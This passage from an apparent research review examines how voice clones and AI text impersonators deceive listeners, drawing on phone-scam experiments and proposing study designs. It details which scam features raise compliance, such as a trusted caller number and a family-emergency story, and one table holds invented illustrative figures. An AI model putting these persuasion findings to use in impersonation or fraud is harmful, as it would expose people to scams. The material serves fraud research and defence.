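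Even in a test with relatives, software can help choose which recording they hear. Fraudsters can discard bad takes, and a researcher can imitate them by generating fifty versions and keeping the one that scores closest to the target. Playing that version to some relatives and a randomly chosen one to others would show how much the selection helps.

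## What a lineup misses about live calls and conversation

A listener in a lineup knows the task is to recognize a voice and can compare several. Someone who answers the phone hears only one voice, often sees a name or number on the screen, and has to follow what the caller wants. Lineup results may therefore underestimate how well a clone would do on a call. They may also overestimate it, since a clone that does well in a lineup may fail as soon as the listener asks a question.

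| Feature of a call | Likely effect on how often people accept the clone |
|---|---|
| The listener attends to the message, not the voice | Higher |
| There are no other voices to choose from | Higher, since no foil can sound like a better match |
| A familiar name or number appears on the screen | Higher |
| The caller wants an answer now | Probably higher, because the listener has less time to doubt |
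| The line is poor | Higher if it hides the clone's flaws, lower if it hides what makes the target recognizable |
| The caller has a story and a request | Higher if the target might plausibly call about it, lower if it sounds like a scam |
| The listener can ask questions | Lower |

Few experiments have tested these directions separately. The WhatsApp experiment by Malinka and colleagues supports the first. None of the players reacted to the fake message, and about a third said afterwards that they had concentrated on the content and that a fake hadn't occurred to them. One player asked to hear the fake message again and still noticed nothing.

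Most features of a live call that help a clone would also help a soundalike, or anyone else who claimed to be the target. A high acceptance rate on a call is therefore weak evidence that the clone is good unless researchers also make the same call in a wrong voice.

### Separating the voice from the number and the story

The largest experiment with real calls predates convincing clones, but its design shows how to vary one feature at a time. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) sent automated calls in March 2017 to 3,000 university employees who knew nothing about the study. A recorded message gave a reason to act and asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The researchers sent each of ten versions to 300 people. They counted people as "possibly tricked" if they entered a digit and didn't later say that the scam had failed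 to convince them.

| What changed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Voice (same tax lawsuit story) | Synthetic: 0.7% | Human: 2.0% |
| Area code (same tax lawsuit story) | Washington, DC: 0.7% | Toll-free: 4.0% |
| Caller name (same payroll story) | None: 7.0% | "W-2 Administration": 10.3% |
| Story (same local area code) | Tax lawsuit: 2.0% | Withheld pay: 7.0% |

The story made a clear difference. The last row of the table compares the stories with the area code held constant, and a gap as large as the one there would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Tu and colleagues' own comparison found a larger gap, with 0.5% tricked by messages claiming to be from the tax agency and 6.5% by messages claiming to be from a made-up payroll office, but those calls also came from different area codes.

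The tests don't fully support the researchers' claim that spoofed caller ID is the key factor. Switching to a toll-free number had a significant effect, but displaying a plausible office name did not. Most of the calls went to voicemail, so a number could have worked by getting people to pick up rather than by making them believe the message.

Six employees fell for the human voice and two for the synthetic one. That difference isn't statistically significant, but with so few people tricked, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Neither voice imitated anyone the employees knew, so the result is about whether a voice sounds real, not whether it sounds like a particular person.

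### Calls in the voice of a relative

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (Sharevski and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation much closer to the fraud that worries families. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair volunteered a voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the participants' accounts and concluded that the combination of a cloned voice and a trusted number was highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work especially well in a supposed family emergency.

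This is useful evidence about how such a call feels to the recipient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cloned voice, because the calls combined a familiar voice with a trusted number and a story. To separate the effects of the voice and the number, the researchers would have needed calls in a stranger's voice from the trusted number, and calls in the cloned voice from an unknown number. Seven people are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the 95% confidence interval would have extended down to 59%.

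In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) had far more participants but no live calls. They randomly assigned 4,100 American adults to recordings or transcripts of calls and asked those who got a scam whether they would comply. Across five scam scenarios, 16.5% said they would or were unsure. This rate was highest, at 36.1%, for a plea from a sister in distress, spoken in a cloned voice. It was 32.6% for a donation request and 24.1% for a scenario involving the police and a grandmother, both with human voices. The published odds ratios imply a rate of only about 9% for a call about a MasterCard account, and the rate for a call about a Gmail account was not significantly different.

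The gap between 9% and 36% can't be attributed to the clone, because the MasterCard call and the sister's call differ in voice, story and the caller's relationship to the listener. The donation request did nearly as well as the sister's call without a clone or a family tie. Participants were also only saying what they would do if a sister called like this. The voice wasn't their own sister's, so they had no memory of the real voice to compare with the clone.

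The experiment does separate the effect of the voice from that of the story in the MasterCard, Gmail and donation scenarios, because the same five AI systems voiced all three. But the callers were fictional strangers. Heiding and colleagues also found that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people rated the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was human. That fits the idea that the message matters more than the sound, although people may have rated the caller as persuasive because they had already decided to comply.

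"Would" and "might" are also only survey answers. The true rate could be higher, because a frightened parent on the phone has seconds to decide, while a survey respondent has time to say no. It could also be lower, because saying yes to a researcher has no consequences.

### The same scam script in human and AI voices

*Can You Tell It's AI?* reports an experiment that controlled the story more tightly. Two men and two generic AI voices read the same four scam openings, about a bank account, taxes, a lottery and a prize, once calmly and once urgently. The 22 listeners each heard all 16 clips and labeled each clip human, AI or "unsure". They were right 37.5% of the time, and their average d′ was about zero.

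The researchers describe this as worse than guessing, but they counted every "unsure" as a mistake, so a listener who chose at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The d′ is the better measure, and it means the listeners couldn't tell the two kinds of voice apart.

The human and AI readers had identical scripts, so the wording alone couldn't reveal which voice was real, but it could still bias the answers. Some participants labeled certain scripts AI because they assumed that banks use automated callers. In the bank scenario, the most common answer was "human" for both AI clips and "AI" for both human ones. With only two human speakers and two AI voices, an odd-sounding reader could also have produced this pattern.

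This experiment isolates the effect of an AI voice on judgments of realness. Participants did not have to say who was calling or whether they would comply, and none of the voices was a clone. The experiment therefore leaves open whether reading the same script in a cloned voice familiar to the listener would have any additional effect.

### The right voice with the wrong words

People on the phone can judge who is speaking from both the sound of the voice and what the speaker says. *Top-down effect of dialogue coherence on perceived speaker identity* notes that researchers don't yet know exactly how listeners combine the two to notice a change of speaker. A caller using a cloned voice can match the target's timbre and accent but use words the target never uses, get the details of a holiday wrong or express opinions the target doesn't hold. The Ferrari executive who asked about a recommended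 book was testing the caller's memory. Sharevski and colleagues' participants saw no immediate defense except a family codeword, which also tests what the caller knows and works however good the voice is.

A text lineup can test content without voice. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) took GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 80% the researchers had predicted, and readers of philosophy blogs succeeded 48% of the time. On two of the questions, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often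 than Dennett's.

Ordinary participants scored near 20%, but their task was to find the answer written by a human philosopher, whereas the experts had to judge which answer came from a particular person.

If Dennett's answer has the same advantage over each of the other four, the experts' 51% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. The same experts would then pick Dennett over a single answer from the model about 77% of the time, which means they could recognize him, but not reliably.

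This lineup also reversed the design proposed for voices. It had one real answer among four imitations, so a reader could find Dennett by eliminating the answers that sounded like a machine. Answers by a philosopher who shares many of Dennett's views could be added as the equivalent of a soundalike. To score well, the model would then have to do more than sound like that sort of philosopher.

Published philosophy also shows only a narrow part of a person. Families know jokes, habits and shared memories, and some of these come out only in conversation. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this with live text chats. An interrogator chatted for up to ten minutes with two people, a friend and an impersonator, and then said which was which. In ten groups of three friends, interrogators identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing.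 They said they relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts.

The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the lead author from ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Friends and colleagues chose the author over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds, so the AI won 35% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 57%. A perfect imitation would win half the time, which is within that interval, so the data are consistent with anything from a poor impersonator to a perfect one. When the AI competed with a human friend who was also imitating the author, interrogators preferred the AI in 7 of 10 rounds, but that difference could also be chance. The system ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

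Everyone had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper. The researchers banned personal questions, such as what the interrogator had given the target for a birthday, because a single one could end the game. But such questions are the check that a suspicious relative would be most likely to use on a phone call, and a test of memory has to allow them.

Other text experiments asked different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), participants mistook the best imitation for a human in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best imitation made by prompting alone. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, these participants knew the person being imitated but were asked whether their single chat partner was human. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the Individual Turing Test, in which people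 ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. The imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Some methods were better at everyday style and others at opinions, which is a reason to score the two separately.

### From a lineup to a call to a conversation

Three tests in sequence would show where a clone succeeds or fails. The lineup comes first because it costs little to run, puts no one under pressure and measures the voice by itself. If listeners who know the target reject the clone in the lineup but accept it on a call, something other than its likeness to the target's voice is probably helping to convince them.

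The second test is a scripted call to people who know the target and have agreed to receive study calls. The researcher varies the voice (real, clone or soundalike) and what the screen shows (the target's name or an unknown number). Every call uses the same message, which contains a harmless request, such as texting back a word. Afterwards, participants say who they think called. Their answer and their compliance are separate results, because someone may recognize the target and ignore the request, or doubt the voice and comply anyway.

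These invented results show why the soundalike is still necessary:

| Screen shows | Real voice accepted | Clone accepted | Soundalike accepted | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown number | 90% | 60% | 15% | 0.60 |
| The target's name | 98% | 95% | 85% | 0.77 |

When calls come from the target's number, 95% of people would accept the clone, but 85% would also accept the soundalike, another person's voice. A researcher who tested only the clone would miss the second figure. Showing the target's name on the screen raises the clone's acceptance by 35 points and the soundalike's by 70, so most of the clone's success in the second row comes from the name. Relative acceptance is also less reliable there, because only 13 points separate the real voice from the soundalike.

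Each participant should get only one call about a given target, because they could compare a second call with the first. Testing different stories would multiply the number of groups, so it makes sense to vary the voice and the screen first and add a second story only if the results are clear.

The third test is a live conversation in which the listener can ask anything. The researcher can vary sound and content independently, which gives four conditions. In the first, the target talks normally. In the second, the target speaks through voice conversion into a clone of their own voice, so only the sound is artificial. In the third, a stranger supplies the answers through an earpiece and the target repeats them in their real voice. In the fourth, the stranger speaks through the clone. If listeners reject the third condition as often as the fourth, the wrong words are enough to expose an impostor,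 and a better clone wouldn't help.

Repeating someone else's answers and converting a voice both take time, so the researcher should give every condition the same delay. It would also help to record when the listener first expresses doubt. This would distinguish a clone that passes for two minutes from one that fails at the greeting, even if every listener has detected both by the end.

### Limits on deceiving participants

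Warning people that a call may be fake changes how they listen, which is a scientific reason not to warn them. Tu and colleagues gave no warning, and their university's ethics board approved calls to people who hadn't consented. The researchers reduced the risk by calling each person once, not recording which digits anyone pressed, and briefing the IT help desk beforehand. They explained the study at the end of the call, so anyone who hung up early missed the explanation.

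Some recipients complained, and the board paused the experiment for about 12 hours before deciding that the benefits outweighed the harm. One school had already emailed its staff a warning. The human resources department had refused to let the researchers use its name. These were reactions to a robotic message about taxes and pay. A call in a daughter's voice could distress a parent much more, and the parent would get an explanation only afterward.

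Researchers can ask for consent afterwards, as the cold-call experiment in *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) did for keeping participants' data. This gives participants control over their data, but only after they have been deceived. A better compromise is to ask them in advance to consent to some unspecified deception. They agree that, during the next month, they may receive study calls whose purpose the researchers will explain later. If most of the calls are ordinary ones from the real person, participants have less reason to suspect each one. They will still be somewhat more alert than the public, so the results will probably understate how often a clone would pass unnoticed.

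Even with such consent, the caller should never report an accident, an arrest or a kidnapping, or ask for money, passwords or real identity numbers. Right after the call, the researcher should explain the deception to everyone, including people who hang up, and let them withdraw. These limits leave a gap in the evidence because researchers cannot realistically test the family emergency scenario on unsuspecting relatives, and participants in both the interviews and the survey found that scenario the most compelling.

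Tests of content also raise a privacy problem, because a person's messages contain other people's secrets. Wellyanto and colleagues used an archive of 434,085 messages exchanged with 2,949 people. The lead author kept the raw messages on his own device, removed names and sensitive conversations before using the rest, and had a person check the AI's replies for leaks. The researchers destroyed the processed messages when the study closed.
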